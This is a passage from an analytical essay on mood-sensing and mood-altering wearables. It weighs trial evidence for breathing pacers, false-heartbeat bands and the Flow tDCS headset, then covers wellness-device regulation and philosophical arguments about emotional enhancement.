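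A compromise is to give an interpretation along with the reasons for it. Kim, Kim and colleagues built MindScope, a system that estimates a user's stress level and explains how it reached the estimate. Reasons make it easier to disagree: if an app shows that a score is high mainly because of a fast pulse, someone who has just had two coffees can discount it. Howell and colleagues propose showing several conflicting interpretations, so that wearers feel free to reject some. Neither idea solves the problem if people only glance at the score.

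### How apps word their feedback

Products on sale in 2018 mostly told wearers how they felt. In *Emotional Biosensing*, Howell and colleagues describe a wristband called Feel, which sorted its wearer's state into categories such as "joyful" and "distressed" and offered "Mood Booster" exercises. Moodmetric scored mood from 0 to 100. Spire, a clip-on breathing sensor, suggested a "quick breathing exercise", and Howell and colleagues ask how a wearer would react to that suggestion during a family emergency.

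Newer products, such as Huawei's and Fitbit's, often label how wearers feel and invite them to correct the label or add to it. But wearers see the label before they respond, so it may already have influenced their answer.

Some apps now have an AI coach, a chatbot that discusses the wearer's data. WHOOP's chatbot described the app's stress score as physiological. But a chatbot composes new sentences each time, so it may tell the wearer "You seem stressed today" in the next conversation. Hollis and colleagues shifted people's ratings by changing only a short description.

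A coach may also guess the wearer's feelings better than a watch because the wearer has told the coach about a quarrel the day before. The wearer could then easily credit the sensor with an insight that came from the conversation, and trust its next reading too much.

It would be better for the device to report the measurement and ask an open question: "Your heart rate has been higher than usual for 20 minutes, although you have hardly moved. Do you know why?" This would still prompt people who tend to overlook their emotions to notice them, without telling them what they feel. Developers would benefit too, because the answers would come from people who had not yet seen a label.

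## Whether devices that claim to improve mood work

Some devices sold to improve mood guide the wearer's breathing or tap a slow pulse on the wrist, and others pass a weak current through the skin. In the best experiments, some of these devices made people slightly less anxious during a short stressful task, and one headset modestly reduced symptoms in people with depression. Those experiments did not test whether a device improves healthy people's everyday mood over weeks, which is probably what most buyers want.

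### Breathing in time with a vibration

A breathing pacer gives the wearer a slow rhythm to follow, often between five and nine breaths a minute. Breathing this slowly raises heart rate variability whether or not the wearer feels calmer. In biofeedback, the wearer also sees or feels a measurement of their body, such as heart rate variability, and tries to change it.

One preregistered experiment tested a breathing pacer that vibrated against the abdomen, weakly for inhaling and more strongly for exhaling. The 97 participants, who thought the study was about creativity, did two rounds of timed word puzzles. Only one group felt the vibrations during the second round. Compared with the control group, the pacer group's anxiety fell by about 3 points on a questionnaire where scores were around 40. The researchers also predicted that the pacer would increase positive feelings and reduce negative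 ones, but found neither effect.

The control group felt no vibrations, so slow breathing, distraction or the expectation of help could each explain the lower anxiety. A sham pacer could vibrate at the wearer's normal breathing rate, which would feel similar without slowing the breath.

Longer studies have problems too. *A Survey on Wearable Sensors for Mental Health Monitoring* describes eight weeks of biofeedback from a device worn on the chest, during which patients' anxiety scores fell by three points on a questionnaire with a maximum score of six. That is a large drop, but the patients also followed a remote stress-management programme, and some would probably have improved anyway.

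### A false heartbeat on the wrist

EmotionCheck, a wristband that Jean Costa and colleagues at Cornell University presented in 2016, vibrates on the wrist like a slow pulse. People judge how they feel partly from their bodies, so someone who seems to feel a slow heartbeat may conclude that they are calm. In The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Researchers Create Mental Health Personal Aid* (2018), Costa said that wearers who aren't really thinking about the vibrations have the impression that they are "actually feeling" their own pulse.

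The set-up and results of the main experiment appear in a review by Sun, Lu and colleagues (2023), *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation*. The 67 participants were students who had to give a presentation, and there were four conditions:

- no vibration
- vibration at the student's real heart rate
- vibration at 60 beats per minute, presented as a heartbeat
- the same 60 beats per minute without any explanation

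Students who felt the slow false heartbeat were less anxious than those who felt nothing (p = 0.014) and those who felt their real heart rate (p = 0.018). Both heartbeat groups felt tapping on their wrists, so the tapping alone can't explain the difference between them.

Sun and colleagues report no significant difference between slow vibrations explained as a heartbeat and slow vibrations left unexplained. The heartbeat explanation may be unnecessary, but with only about 17 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

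A similar band, Doppel, vibrated 20% more slowly than the wearer's resting heart rate while people prepared a speech. All 52 participants were falsely told that the band measured blood pressure, and the control group wore it switched off. According to Sun and colleagues, people who felt the vibration reported less anxiety and had lower skin conductance. They had no reason to expect a blood pressure monitor to calm them, which is good evidence that expectation doesn't fully explain the effect. The experiment can't rule out distraction, because no group felt a faster or irregular vibration.

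The published effect sizes for EmotionCheck, Doppel and the breathing pacer are small, between 0.28 and 0.38 standard deviations. EmotionCheck's 0.38 is hard to reconcile with its p-values, because in an unadjusted comparison of two groups of 17, a difference would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations to reach significance. The researchers may have adjusted for how anxious students were beforehand, which could explain the mismatch. Either way, results from such small groups need repeating.

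Studies of feedback that follows a person's real heartbeat have conflicting results. In the EmotionCheck experiment, students who felt their real heart rate were more anxious than those who felt the slow one. But Sun and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people afraid of enclosed spaces spent 30 minutes in a small chamber. Those who heard tones that followed their real heart rate were less afraid afterwards than those who heard steady tones or none. Kim, Whitmore and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Emotional Effects of Enhanced Interoception via Heartbeat-Synchronized Haptic Feedback*, gave 30 people real, sham or no heartbeat vibrations during frightening and funny film clips. Real feedback seemed to make the frightening clips less disturbing, but the effect was no longer significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. Any effect was more on arousal than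 on valence.

Only four of the 25 studies in the review by Sun and colleagues were rated "good", and 21 took place at universities with mostly student participants. The reviewers conclude that this kind of feedback is effective. That conclusion seems too confident, since the studies targeted emotions as different as lust, fear and speech anxiety, and 17 used feedback that was neither genuine nor live.

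Makers sometimes cite changes in the body as evidence that their devices improve mood, but mood and bodily responses don't always change together. In an experiment with 24 people, a forearm device that imitated slow stroking lowered reported anxiety without changing the body's stress response. *Haptic Biofeedback for Wakeful Rest* (2025) found that vibrations based on heart rate slowed the heart at the wrist, forearm and shoulder, but people felt most rested with the device on the forearm or shoulder. A slower pulse is therefore not enough to show that a wristband makes its wearer feel better.

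### Stimulating the vagus nerve through the skin

The vagus nerve connects the brain with the heart, lungs and gut, and carries much of the parasympathetic activity that slows the heart. One of its branches reaches the skin of the outer ear, where a clip can stimulate it with weak electrical pulses. Other devices press against the neck, where the main nerve runs. Most of the nerve's fibres carry signals towards the brain, so stimulating them could plausibly affect mood.

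The US Food and Drug Administration's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025) for another device lists vagus nerve stimulation among the existing treatments for depression. The established treatment uses an electrode that surgeons wrap around the nerve in the neck, whereas a clip on the ear stimulates a small branch of the nerve through the skin. The implant's results are therefore weak evidence about the clip.

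A fair trial of an ear clip that stimulates the vagus nerve would give the sham group the same tingling sensation by stimulating the earlobe, which the nerve hardly supplies. Participants would also have to report their mood, because a change in heart rate would suggest only that the stimulation had reached the nerve.

### The home trial of the Flow headset

The strongest evidence for any wearable in this section comes from studies of patients using the Flow headset. The headset delivers transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), a steady current between two electrodes on the forehead. The current is too weak to make brain cells fire, but it shifts their resting voltage so that they fire more or less easily. One electrode sits over the left prefrontal cortex, where the current is supposed to increase activity.

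Woodham, Selvaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Home-based transcranial direct current stimulation treatment for major depressive disorder*, randomly assigned 174 adults with at least moderate depression to an active or a sham headset. Participants were to complete 36 half-hour sessions at home over ten weeks. The active headset delivered 2 milliamps throughout. The sham delivered up to 1 milliamp for less than a minute at the start and end of each session, to produce a similar tingling. About 63% of participants were also taking antidepressants.

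Interviewers scored depression on the Hamilton scale, which runs from 0 to 52, without knowing which headset each participant had. Both groups started at about 19 points. The active group improved by 9.4 points and the sham group by 7.1, a difference of 2.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 4.0), or 0.37 standard deviations. Quality of life did not differ significantly between the groups.

The results sound more impressive as response rates, the share of people whose symptoms fell by at least half. Woodham and colleagues report 58.3% for the active group and 37.8% for the sham group, though they also use 26.9% for the sham group in their discussion. FDA gives 54.4% and 26.9% for the same trial. With either set of figures, the gap looks large partly because of where the cut-off lies. Halving a score of 19 takes an improvement of about 9.5 points, almost exactly the active group's average,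 so a small shift in the average moves many people past the cut-off. If improvements were normally distributed, the two averages would imply response rates of only about 49% and 35%.

Flow Neuroscience, which makes the headset, sponsored the trial, recruited participants partly through its own website and randomly assigned them to groups. The researchers had no access to the assignment list. This arrangement is common, but people recruited through the maker's website may be unusually hopeful about the product.

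### Whether patients knew which headset they had

At the end of the ten weeks, 77.6% of the active group and 59.3% of the sham group guessed that they had the active headset. Overall, about 60% guessed correctly, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. FDA's document breaks down the average improvement by what people guessed:

| Headset | Guessed "active" | Guessed "sham" |
|---|---|---|
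| Active | 11.1 points (57 people) | 7.2 points (17 people) |
| Sham | 8.6 points (43 people) | 6.7 points (32 people) |

People who had the sham headset but believed it was active improved more than people who had the active headset but believed it was a sham. The improvement may have caused the belief, because participants guessed which headset they had after ten weeks, when those who felt better had good reason to think it was active. The result therefore doesn't show that belief mattered more than the current.

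To see how much the guesses could matter, one can calculate what the sham group's result would have been if 77.6% of them had also guessed "active":

0.776 × 8.58 + 0.224 × 6.66 ≈ 8.15 points

Among people with complete data, the active group improved by 10.27 points, so the difference falls from 2.47 to 2.12. This is reassuring, but some of the remaining difference could still come from belief, because the calculation treats everyone who guessed "active" as equally convinced. Among those who guessed "active", 58% in the active group were fairly or very certain, compared with 42% in the sham group. Skin redness may have given some of them a clue, since 63.5% of the active group reported it, compared with 18.5% of the sham group.

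### Trials that found no effect, and the FDA's decision

The main trials that found no effect came before this one. The most relevant, by Borrione and colleagues in Brazil, used the same headset with 210 patients for six weeks. One group received active stimulation with an online therapy programme, another active stimulation with ordinary internet browsing, and a third sham stimulation with browsing. The groups did not differ significantly. Woodham and colleagues also cite two smaller home trials that found no significant effect on their main measures, and a large German trial in which adding tDCS to antidepressants had no detectable benefit.

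Woodham and colleagues suggest that six weeks is too short because the benefit of tDCS appears to grow for up to ten weeks. That may partly explain the different results, but the active group in their own trial was already significantly ahead at week four, so a six-week trial of similar size should have had some chance of detecting the effect. Their participants also had regular video calls with researchers, while the Brazilian patients used the headset unsupervised.

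The two trials may not conflict, because the Brazilian trial's confidence interval includes both zero and an effect as large as the one Woodham and colleagues found. Its estimate for active stimulation alone against sham was −0.25 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.76 to 0.27), where negative numbers appear to favour the active headset. An earlier analysis of 572 patients from nine studies, mostly treated in clinics, also found a modest benefit, with response rates of 30.9% for active stimulation and 18.9% for sham. The stimulation probably helps some depressed patients a little.

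The FDA reached a similar judgement when it approved the headset on 8 December 2025 for adults with moderate to severe depression that is not resistant to medication. It described the benefit as modest and the risks as low, and noted "a moderate level of uncertainty of benefit" because of the guessing, the conflicting trials and the lack of an agreed threshold for meaningful improvement. Two people in the trial had minor burns from dried-out pads.

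American patients need a prescription for the headset, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approves First Home-Use Headset to Treat Depression in US* (2025), while customers in Europe can order it from the company's website for 459 euros. In Britain, people can buy it over the counter for £399, as pharmaphorum's *FDA clears first at-home device for depression* reports, so healthy people can try it too.

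### Devices that sense a state and respond to it

Some designs combine detection with treatment. The version of EmotionCheck that Costa described to The Cornell Daily Sun starts tapping when the wearer's heart rate rises. Such a device can fail because it detects the wrong moments or because its response doesn't help. If it were as accurate as the stress-detecting watch described earlier, about three quarters of its responses would come when the wearer was not stressed. A gentle tap at the wrong moment does little harm, but an electric current could do more.

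*Examining the effect of a wearable, anxiety detection technology*, a pilot study of autistic children, is the closest to a controlled trial of such a wearable. The device, the Anxiety Meter, alerted children to signs of anxiety so that they could start a calming exercise themselves. Under stress in the laboratory, children who used it were more likely than the control group to start one, and their heart rates rose less. Their breathing did not change significantly, so it is unclear whether deep breathing caused the smaller rise in heart rate.

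Researchers could test whether the sensor contributes anything by giving a second group the same number of alerts or vibrations at random times. If random timing worked equally well, a timer could replace the sensor and the software that interprets its data.

A brain implant described by Scangos and colleagues in 2021 illustrates how much a working system can require. The patient was a woman whose severe depression had not responded to other treatments. Surgeons placed temporary electrodes in her brain, and the team spent about ten days searching for a pattern of activity that accompanied her worst symptoms and a place where stimulation relieved them. They then implanted a permanent device that detected the pattern in one region and briefly stimulated another. Her symptoms improved quickly, but the report covered only one patient and had no sham comparison. A headband lacks the access to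 deep brain regions and the days of individual mapping that this system depended on.

### From patients to healthy people

A headset that lifts the mood of depressed people may not make healthy people happier, because many treatments help only people who have the problem they treat. Iron tablets, for example, relieve tiredness in people who lack iron but don't give extra energy to people who have enough.

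The same could be true of tDCS. According to the usual explanation, which pharmaphorum repeats, it works by stimulating an area that is often underactive in people with depression. Healthy people would have no such deficit to correct, and if the explanation is wrong, the company loses its main reason for expecting the headset to work in them.

The Flow trial can't show whether the device makes healthy people happier, because it admitted only people who scored at least 16 on the Hamilton depression scale. Remission meant a score of 7 or less, so participants had to drop at least 9 points to reach it. Many healthy people would start below 7 and couldn't drop that far however happy they became, because the scale measures symptoms such as poor sleep and loss of appetite. Relieving these symptoms is valuable, but it isn't the same as making someone happier.

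The inference is more reasonable for someone whose mood is persistently low but who is not ill enough to qualify for the trial, because there is no sharp boundary between mild depression and ordinary unhappiness. But the benefit might be smaller for such people, with the same skin irritation. The only good way to find out would be a sham-controlled trial in this group.

### From ten calm minutes to a better mood

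Makers of vibrating wristbands can point to experiments on healthy people, but these lasted a single session and measured anxiety about one task. Suppose a band makes Maria noticeably calmer for ten minutes before a presentation. That is about 1% of a 16-hour day, so unless the calm spreads to the rest of the day, her mood that week will be much the same.

If the band helps a presentation go well, Maria might stay cheerful all evening and dread the next one less. But she could also stop noticing the tapping, or come to feel that she can't speak in public without the band. The breathing experiment gives a small reason for caution about wider effects on mood, because anxiety fell but general ratings of positive and negative feelings did not improve, even a few minutes later.

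A better test would give several hundred people either a real band or a convincing sham for two months and ask them several times a day how they felt, including when they weren't wearing it. The Leiden University project collected such reports from hundreds of students for 85 days, so a trial like this is feasible, and a company that sells a $448 wristband could probably afford one.

### If the benefit comes from belief

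In the Flow trial, the sham group improved about three quarters as much as the active group. Not all of that improvement was a placebo effect, because depression often lifts by itself, people tend to enter trials when they feel worst, and participants had regular calls with researchers. Measuring the placebo effect would have required a third group that had the same calls but no headset.

If Maria feels calmer wearing a vibrating band only because she believes it works, an inactive band would have calmed her just as much. The advertising claim "Wearers feel calmer" could still be true, but "Our vibrations make you calmer" would be false, and so would any explanation of how the vibrations calm wearers by acting on the nervous system.

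Calm produced by belief is real calm, so a defender of the band has a strong argument that it hardly matters whether the device itself causes it. A sham cancer treatment can make patients feel better while the tumour grows, but the defender can reply that feelings have no separate disease behind them, so if Maria feels calm, she has what she paid for.

However, it overlooks several problems. Maria could have had the same calm for much less than $448, perhaps from an old watch and a convincing claim that it worked. If she has depression, she may put off a treatment that works better than a sham. The effect may also fade when she reads that the band did no better than an inactive one in a trial, so the company has a reason to avoid running the trial or publicising its result. Some people who feel no different report feeling calmer out of politeness or hope, so testimonials exaggerate even the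 placebo effect.

False heartbeats complicate the question because they are supposed to work partly through the listener's belief that the beat is their own. Sun and colleagues describe an experiment in which people listened to a beat while looking at photographs of victims of violent death. Participants found the photographs most unpleasant when the beat got faster and the experimenters said it was the participant's own heart. The same beat had less effect when the experimenters called it noise. But in another experiment, which used pictures of nude women, a speeding beat raised men's ratings even when they knew it was not their heart, as long as they had been told to pay attention to it. Belief seems to strengthen the effect but does not seem strictly necessary.

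A company could tell buyers that the taps are not their pulse and test whether the band still calms them. If it does, the deception was unnecessary. Otherwise, the product works only while customers believe the taps are their pulse, and that belief is hard to sustain for months because anyone can check their pulse with two fingers.

### How wellness wording avoids medical rules

Companies can often sell such products without any trial, depending on what they say the product is for. US law defines a medical device partly by its intended use. The definition, quoted in Squire Patton Boggs' *FDA Continues to Ease Regulatory Hurdles for Wearable Health Products*, covers products meant to treat disease and those "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". A band that calms people by vibrating seems to fit the second part.

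The FDA nevertheless leaves many of these products alone. Under its nonbinding policy *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, it does not intend to enforce the device rules against low-risk products that make only general wellness claims. Software meant solely to encourage a healthy lifestyle is not legally a device. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) quotes some of the permitted claims, including those to "promote relaxation or manage stress" and to enhance the flow of qi, a form of energy in traditional Chinese thought. Nobody has shown that qi exists, so the exemption doesn't mean that a product works.

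The evidence a company needs before selling a device depends heavily on how it words its claims. It can sell a band that it says "helps you unwind" without a trial. To say that the same band treats an anxiety disorder, it needs the FDA's permission, which usually requires clinical evidence for a new kind of treatment. According to Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), sensor-based wearables also lose their exemption from this requirement if they refer to specific diseases, guide medical treatment or claim to be "medical grade". Exempt wearables may suggest that a wearer see a health professional, but may not name a condition or call a reading abnormal.

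There is a reasonable case for this policy. If every relaxation band needed a trial like Flow's, few small companies could afford to make one, and a vibrating band that doesn't work rarely injures anyone. The main harm is wasted money, which advertising law also addresses. But authorities usually enforce that law only after a product is on sale, and they can pursue only some of the many doubtful claims.

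The exemption covers only low-risk products, which limits its use for brain stimulation. As an example of a product that is not low-risk, the 2019 version of the policy gave a neurostimulation product that claims to improve memory, and Covington notes that all the 2026 changes concern sensors. A headset that sends current through the skull therefore doesn't qualify just because its maker says it will make users happier and doesn't claim that it treats an illness.

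Whether the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation covers a product also depends on the purpose its maker states, such as treating or alleviating a disease, so a wristband sold for relaxation normally falls outside it. But an annex extends the regulation to certain products without a medical purpose, including equipment that sends electrical currents or magnetic fields through the skull to change brain activity. Transitional periods for some of these products are still running in late 2026.

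Medical devices do not necessarily have strong evidence behind them either. According to the FDA, Flow has sold its headset as a depression treatment in the EU and the UK since 2019, about three years before the trial by Woodham and colleagues began.

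## Whether it is good to change one's feelings by device

No current product has been shown to lift the wearer's mood for as long as they like without side effects. Even if one could, it would be an open question whether people should use it, because some situations seem to call for sadness, anger or fear. Most of the philosophical work on this question is about antidepressants, especially Prozac. Much of it also applies to devices that people switch on themselves, but devices that act automatically on a sensor reading raise a further problem.

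### Treatment and enhancement

Emotional enhancement means changing the feelings or mood of a person who has no disorder in order to make them better in some respect. If the person has a disorder, changing their mood to relieve it is therapy. Imagine three people who use the same headset:

- Ruth has severe depression. She barely eats or sleeps, and she can't work.
- Omar's wife died two months ago. He cries every day, but he goes to work and looks after their children.
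- Lena is content with her life and would like to be happier.

Ruth's use is therapy and Lena's is enhancement. Omar's is harder to classify. He has no disorder, so by this definition his use is also enhancement, but he is suffering more than many people with a mild diagnosis, and he only wants to feel less terrible.

The review *Ethical and legal considerations of mood enhancement technology* reports some agreement that mood enhancement means changing mood "above levels of normality", but acknowledges that nobody has made clear what normality is. If it means the population average, Omar is far below it, and lifting his mood to the average would not be enhancement. If it means what most people feel after losing a wife, his grief is already normal, and any relief takes him above it. Normal grief also differs by culture. In rural Greece it can be normal to mourn for five years, while Americans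 are often expected to recover within one.

The average is also an unstable standard. If millions of people like Lena bought headsets that worked, the average mood would rise, and someone who was normal last year would count as abnormally gloomy without having changed. A person's own usual mood is no better as a standard, because any relief would count as enhancement for someone who has been miserable since childhood.

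Medicine can't supply a sharp border either. *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics, pointed out that doctors had no blood test or brain scan for depression and that its symptoms shade into ordinary sadness. It cited the psychiatrist Peter Kramer's argument that doctors had begun to treat milder and milder forms of depression because Prozac relieved them, and that having a cure had thus widened the definition of the illness. At the extreme, the World Health Organization defines health as "complete physical, mental, and social well-being". By that standard even Lena is not fully healthy, and hardly anything would count as enhancement.

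A change in circumstances can also move a person across the border between enhancement and treatment. In *Psychopharmacological enhancement*, the psychiatrist Stein describes Beth, a secretary who was uncomfortable in social situations but managed well in a small town. After her family moved to the city, her new job required her to take part in small groups, and she became so distressed that she often thought of giving up work. Stein thinks the evidence supports treating people like her. He also describes Cliff, a shy man who works in marketing and wants medication so that he stumbles less in presentations. Stein doubts that any universal rule could determine whether that is treatment or enhancement, and would decide case by case.

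The category of disorder can be useful even though its border is blurred. Stein compares categories of disorder to the category of birds, which includes typical members such as robins and atypical ones such as ostriches. Ruth and Lena clearly differ, and the difference affects which risks are worth taking. A small chance of a skin burn is easy to justify for Ruth but harder for Lena. But the label "disorder" doesn't settle whether it would be good for Omar to feel less grief.

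### Kahane's argument about reasons to feel

Kahane approaches that question by distinguishing two sorts of reasons. Hedonic reasons favour feeling good, and affective reasons favour feeling what the situation calls for. He uses them to build an objection to mood enhancers, which he then tries to answer. The objection runs:

1. People have hedonic reasons to feel better.
2. They also have affective reasons, for example to grieve at a loss or to be glad at good news.
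3. When the two conflict, as they do in grief, the affective reasons often take priority.
4. A mood enhancer can make people feel good when they should feel bad.
5. When they should feel good, it can make them feel good for the wrong cause.
6. So mood enhancers corrupt our emotional lives.

The first premise is hard to deny. For physical pain, the only reasons that matter are usually hedonic ones, which concern how good or bad something feels. A headache is not a response to anything that might deserve it, so taking a painkiller for one raises no problem of this kind.

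Some people reject the second premise because we can't choose our feelings. Kahane replies that we can't choose our beliefs either, yet there are clearly reasons to believe some things and not others. Other people accept that there are reasons to feel, but only because feelings lead to useful behaviour. Kahane responds with the example of a person who is about to die. She may have reason to feel satisfaction or regret about her life, or affection for others, even if these feelings can no longer affect what she does.

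For the third premise, Kahane asks us to imagine that a nice holiday could prevent someone from grieving for a loved one. Few of us think it would be right to take that holiday. Kahane accepts that people rightly comfort the bereaved, and that they have good reason to relieve grief that is more intense or lasts longer than is reasonable. He adds that relief may take priority once suffering passes a certain level. On this view, Omar could use the headset to get through an unbearable week, but not to stop grieving altogether.

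The fourth premise follows if the enhancer lifts mood whatever is happening. The fifth is less obvious. Suppose Lena's daughter recovers from an illness and Lena feels happy, but only because of the headset. She feels what she should, but she isn't responding to the recovery. Kahane compares this to a pill that makes people believe something true, where the belief is not based on evidence.

Kahane applies the same reasoning to depression. He holds that when we judge someone to be depressed and in need of treatment, we are primarily judging that their unhappiness is out of proportion to their situation. This seems only partly true. Despair may be a proportionate response for someone who has lost her family and her home, but she would still need help if she had stopped eating.

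### Why Kahane thinks the objection fails

The first of Kahane's two replies to the fifth premise is that second best is better than nothing. He imagines someone who has seen overwhelming evidence for evolution but can't believe in it because of a traditional upbringing. It might be better for this person to come to believe it by taking a pill than not to believe it at all. Similarly, someone who can't grieve because of an emotional inhibition might do better to grieve by artificial means. Such people still respond to their reasons, though indirectly, by taking a step that will bring about the right state of mind.

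His other reply is that a mood enhancer may not bypass reasons at all. A better mood might make it easier to notice what is good and respond to it. If the headset helps Lena enjoy her daughter's jokes, she is responding to the jokes. Kahane says that whether enhancers work this way is partly an empirical question, and researchers could test it with short questionnaires several times a day. A device that raised mood by the same amount whatever had happened would seem merely to cause the feeling, while one that raised it mainly when something good had happened would seem more to help people appreciate it.

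Neither reply helps with the fourth premise, because an enhancer that reduces justified sadness does not make anyone respond better to a loss. Kahane considers the defence that we don't know what we ought to feel overall, but rejects it as too quick. We don't need a complete theory to know that a bereaved person has reason to grieve.

He then argues that the good has priority over the bad in our emotional lives. Most of us think that people should, on the whole, keep their spirits up, even though there is enough misery in the world to justify permanent gloom. This seems to reverse the priority we follow when we act, where preventing harm comes before promoting happiness. If this is right, a device that lifts people's mood will often shift it in the right direction, even if it sometimes weakens a justified sadness.

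This is the most important step in the argument and also the least secure. We may approve of cheerful people for hedonic and practical reasons, because cheerfulness is pleasant and helps them cope. Kahane admits that such reasons play a part, but says they can't fully explain our approval because affective reasons take priority over them. However, he established that priority with cases such as grief, and it may not hold for a person's outlook on life as a whole. If it doesn't, his intuition about cheerfulness can be explained without giving good a special priority over bad.

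Finally, Kahane argues that our emotional lives are already awry, so there is no healthy natural state for an enhancer to corrupt. He cites research from 1978 to 2006 which found that people's typical level of well-being depends heavily on innate differences, and that they tend to return to it even after a lottery win, a disabling accident or the death of a spouse. A gloomy person may therefore be gloomy because of their genes rather than because they see the world more accurately.

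Kahane acknowledges exceptions to this pattern. People don't adapt to constant noise, for example, and those with severe disabilities don't always regain their earlier well-being. The two findings also support different conclusions. Some people have good reason to lift their mood because they are innately gloomy. But if the bereaved recover faster than they think they should, they grieve too little, and a mood-lifting headset would make this worse.

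Kahane thinks some people might benefit from "negative mood enhancement", which would help them to feel bad when they have reason to. People already treat it as an achievement when someone finally grieves for a childhood loss after years of therapy. He also imagines enhancers that would make people more responsive to both good and bad, but he does not expect them soon.

He concludes that the objection is serious but does not rule out mood enhancement, because enhancers would probably improve many people's emotional lives on balance. That seems right for someone who rarely enjoys anything despite having much to enjoy. The argument is weaker for Lena, who already responds well to her life, and weakest for Omar, who has an excellent reason to be sad.

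### The hedonist's reply and the experience machine

A hedonist would say that Kahane has made the question harder than it is. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain, so in their view Omar's grief may be useful but is never good for him in itself.

The hedonist can explain the holiday example without affective reasons. When a man avoids grief by going on holiday, we disapprove because we suspect that he didn't love his wife and would make an unreliable friend. But if Omar loved his wife, remembers her fondly and looks after their children as well as ever, and the headset removes only the pain, the hedonist sees no loss. The hedonist may add that it would be cruel to tell Kahane's dying woman that she has reason to feel regret when she can do nothing about it.

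The best-known argument against hedonism is the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. The machine can give people any experiences they like. Someone who plugs in might believe that she is writing a great novel or making friends while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. If only experiences mattered, she should plug in permanently, provided that this made her life more pleasant. Many people would refuse. Nozick concludes that we also want to do things, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with reality. The President's Council similarly argues that we don't want the pleasure of playing baseball without playing it.

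One reply to Nozick's argument is that people refuse to enter the experience machine for reasons other than valuing reality, such as worry about the family they would leave behind or about the machine breaking down. Another reply reverses the question. Suppose you learned that you had been in the machine all along and could now leave for a real life that you didn't remember. Anyone who would hesitate must care about something besides reality, and part of their reluctance to enter may be attachment to the life they already have. This weakens Nozick's argument but does not refute it, since a person can hesitate to leave and still think that reality matters a great deal.

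Kahane says that preventing grief would distort our relation to what matters, as entering the experience machine would. The comparison is imperfect because the machine gives its users false beliefs, whereas Omar still knows that his wife is dead. Saying that he has lost touch with reality assumes that feelings can be out of touch with it even when every belief is true. The comparison therefore can't independently support the existence of affective reasons, although it does show what is at stake if they exist.

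A false-heartbeat wristband is closer to the experience machine in one respect, because it is supposed to work partly through a false belief. But the deception is small, and a wearer who knows about it and still chooses the band has hardly abandoned reality.

### Whether the changed feelings are one's own

People also worry that feelings produced by a drug or device are inauthentic, meaning that they don't belong to the person who has them. This worry is different from Kahane's. Omar's grief fits his situation, but it might still make him feel unlike himself. Someone else may have been cheerful at the wrong moments since childhood, and that cheerfulness may be their own even though it doesn't fit.

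The President's Council illustrates the worry with a young man who takes Ecstasy at a party, tells a woman he hardly knows that he loves her, and proposes marriage. He means it at the time, but the Council calls his feelings "doubly fake" because they are neither based on anything about her nor truly his.

The Council is much more cautious about antidepressants. It discusses Sally, a patient in Kramer's *Listening to Prozac*, who was 41, extremely timid, and had been stuck in one job for 18 years. On Prozac she negotiated a promotion, began to date, and married. She said the drug had let her true personality emerge, and she refused to stop taking it. The Council wonders what her husband should think and, imagining her without the drug, asks, "Would Sally be Sally?" But it also says it would be wrong and unfair to accuse such people of living falsely. Sally's happiness came from her marriage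 and her work, which the drug only made possible.

Tess, another of Kramer's patients, had brought up her nine siblings after their father died, and later went from one abusive relationship to the next. An older antidepressant ended her depression, but on Prozac she also became confident and sociable. When she came off it, she told Kramer that she no longer felt like herself. Philip, by contrast, felt well on Prozac for six months and hated it, because cheerfulness seemed phony to him after his troubled youth.

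Such cases count strongly against the idea that an artificial cause always produces an inauthentic feeling. But recognising a feeling as one's own is not enough to make it authentic, though some philosophers think it is. The man at the party presumably recognises his love as his own until the drug wears off, and a drug that makes people more confident may also make them more confident that they have found their true selves.

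Tess preferred her medicated self both on Prozac and after several weeks without it, when she asked for it again. That is better evidence than her feelings on the drug alone. Philip, by contrast, rejected his cheerfulness even while he had it. Wearers of a device could make a comparison like Tess's more easily if its effects stopped soon after they took it off. On a day without it, they could decide whether they liked who they had been the day before.

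On another view, a change is a person's own if they freely chose it after thinking it through, because the drug or device is then only the means. *Ethical and legal considerations of mood enhancement technology* describes scholars who see enhancement as a form of self-expression and think a ban would violate people's autonomy. This is a good reason to let adults decide for themselves. But free choice mainly determines who is responsible. Dr Jekyll is answerable for what Mr Hyde does because he chose to drink the potion, but his choice doesn't make the resulting feelings wise. The same is true of the man at the party, who may also have chosen the Ecstasy freely.

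It also matters who decides which self is the true one. Lavazza (2018), in *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity*, draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's warning that people can justify almost any interference by claiming to free someone's "true self". Tess could say that the confident Tess was the real one, but it would be much more worrying if a relative or a company had said it for her.

### Pressure to be cheerful

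Even if each person chooses freely, many people's choices together can change what others expect. The President's Council fears a "mood-brightened society" in which it becomes normal for students and employees to adjust their moods. Steinert and Friedrich worry that people will feel pressure to use devices to keep their emotions within what others consider "normal".

Suppose ten people apply for a job as a receptionist, and five of them wear a band that makes them seem warm and relaxed. The other five are as friendly as before but now look gloomy by comparison. If they buy bands too, all ten have the same chance of getting the job as they did at the start, and each has paid for a device. They may enjoy feeling relaxed, which is a real benefit, but they can no longer easily refuse to wear the band.

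The Council offers this as a possible danger and presents no evidence that antidepressants had produced such a society. People also face pressure to smile at work without any device, and a band might make that pressure easier to bear for someone who finds it exhausting. On the other hand, making it easier to bear could leave less reason to remove it. (Matters become worse when an employer requires the device.)

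### Losing the motive to fix a bad situation

Bad feelings can also be useful. The Council compares them to the pain that makes us take our hand off a hot stove. Someone who is miserable in a job has a motive to look for another one, and someone ashamed of a lie has a motive to apologise. The Council's extreme example is soma, the drug in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, which keeps people so content that they never want a better life.

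Suppose Maria's landlord has ignored a leaking roof for months. Her anger makes her write letters, talk to the neighbours and look up her rights. A headset that kept her calm might leave her living with the leak, which would mainly benefit the landlord.

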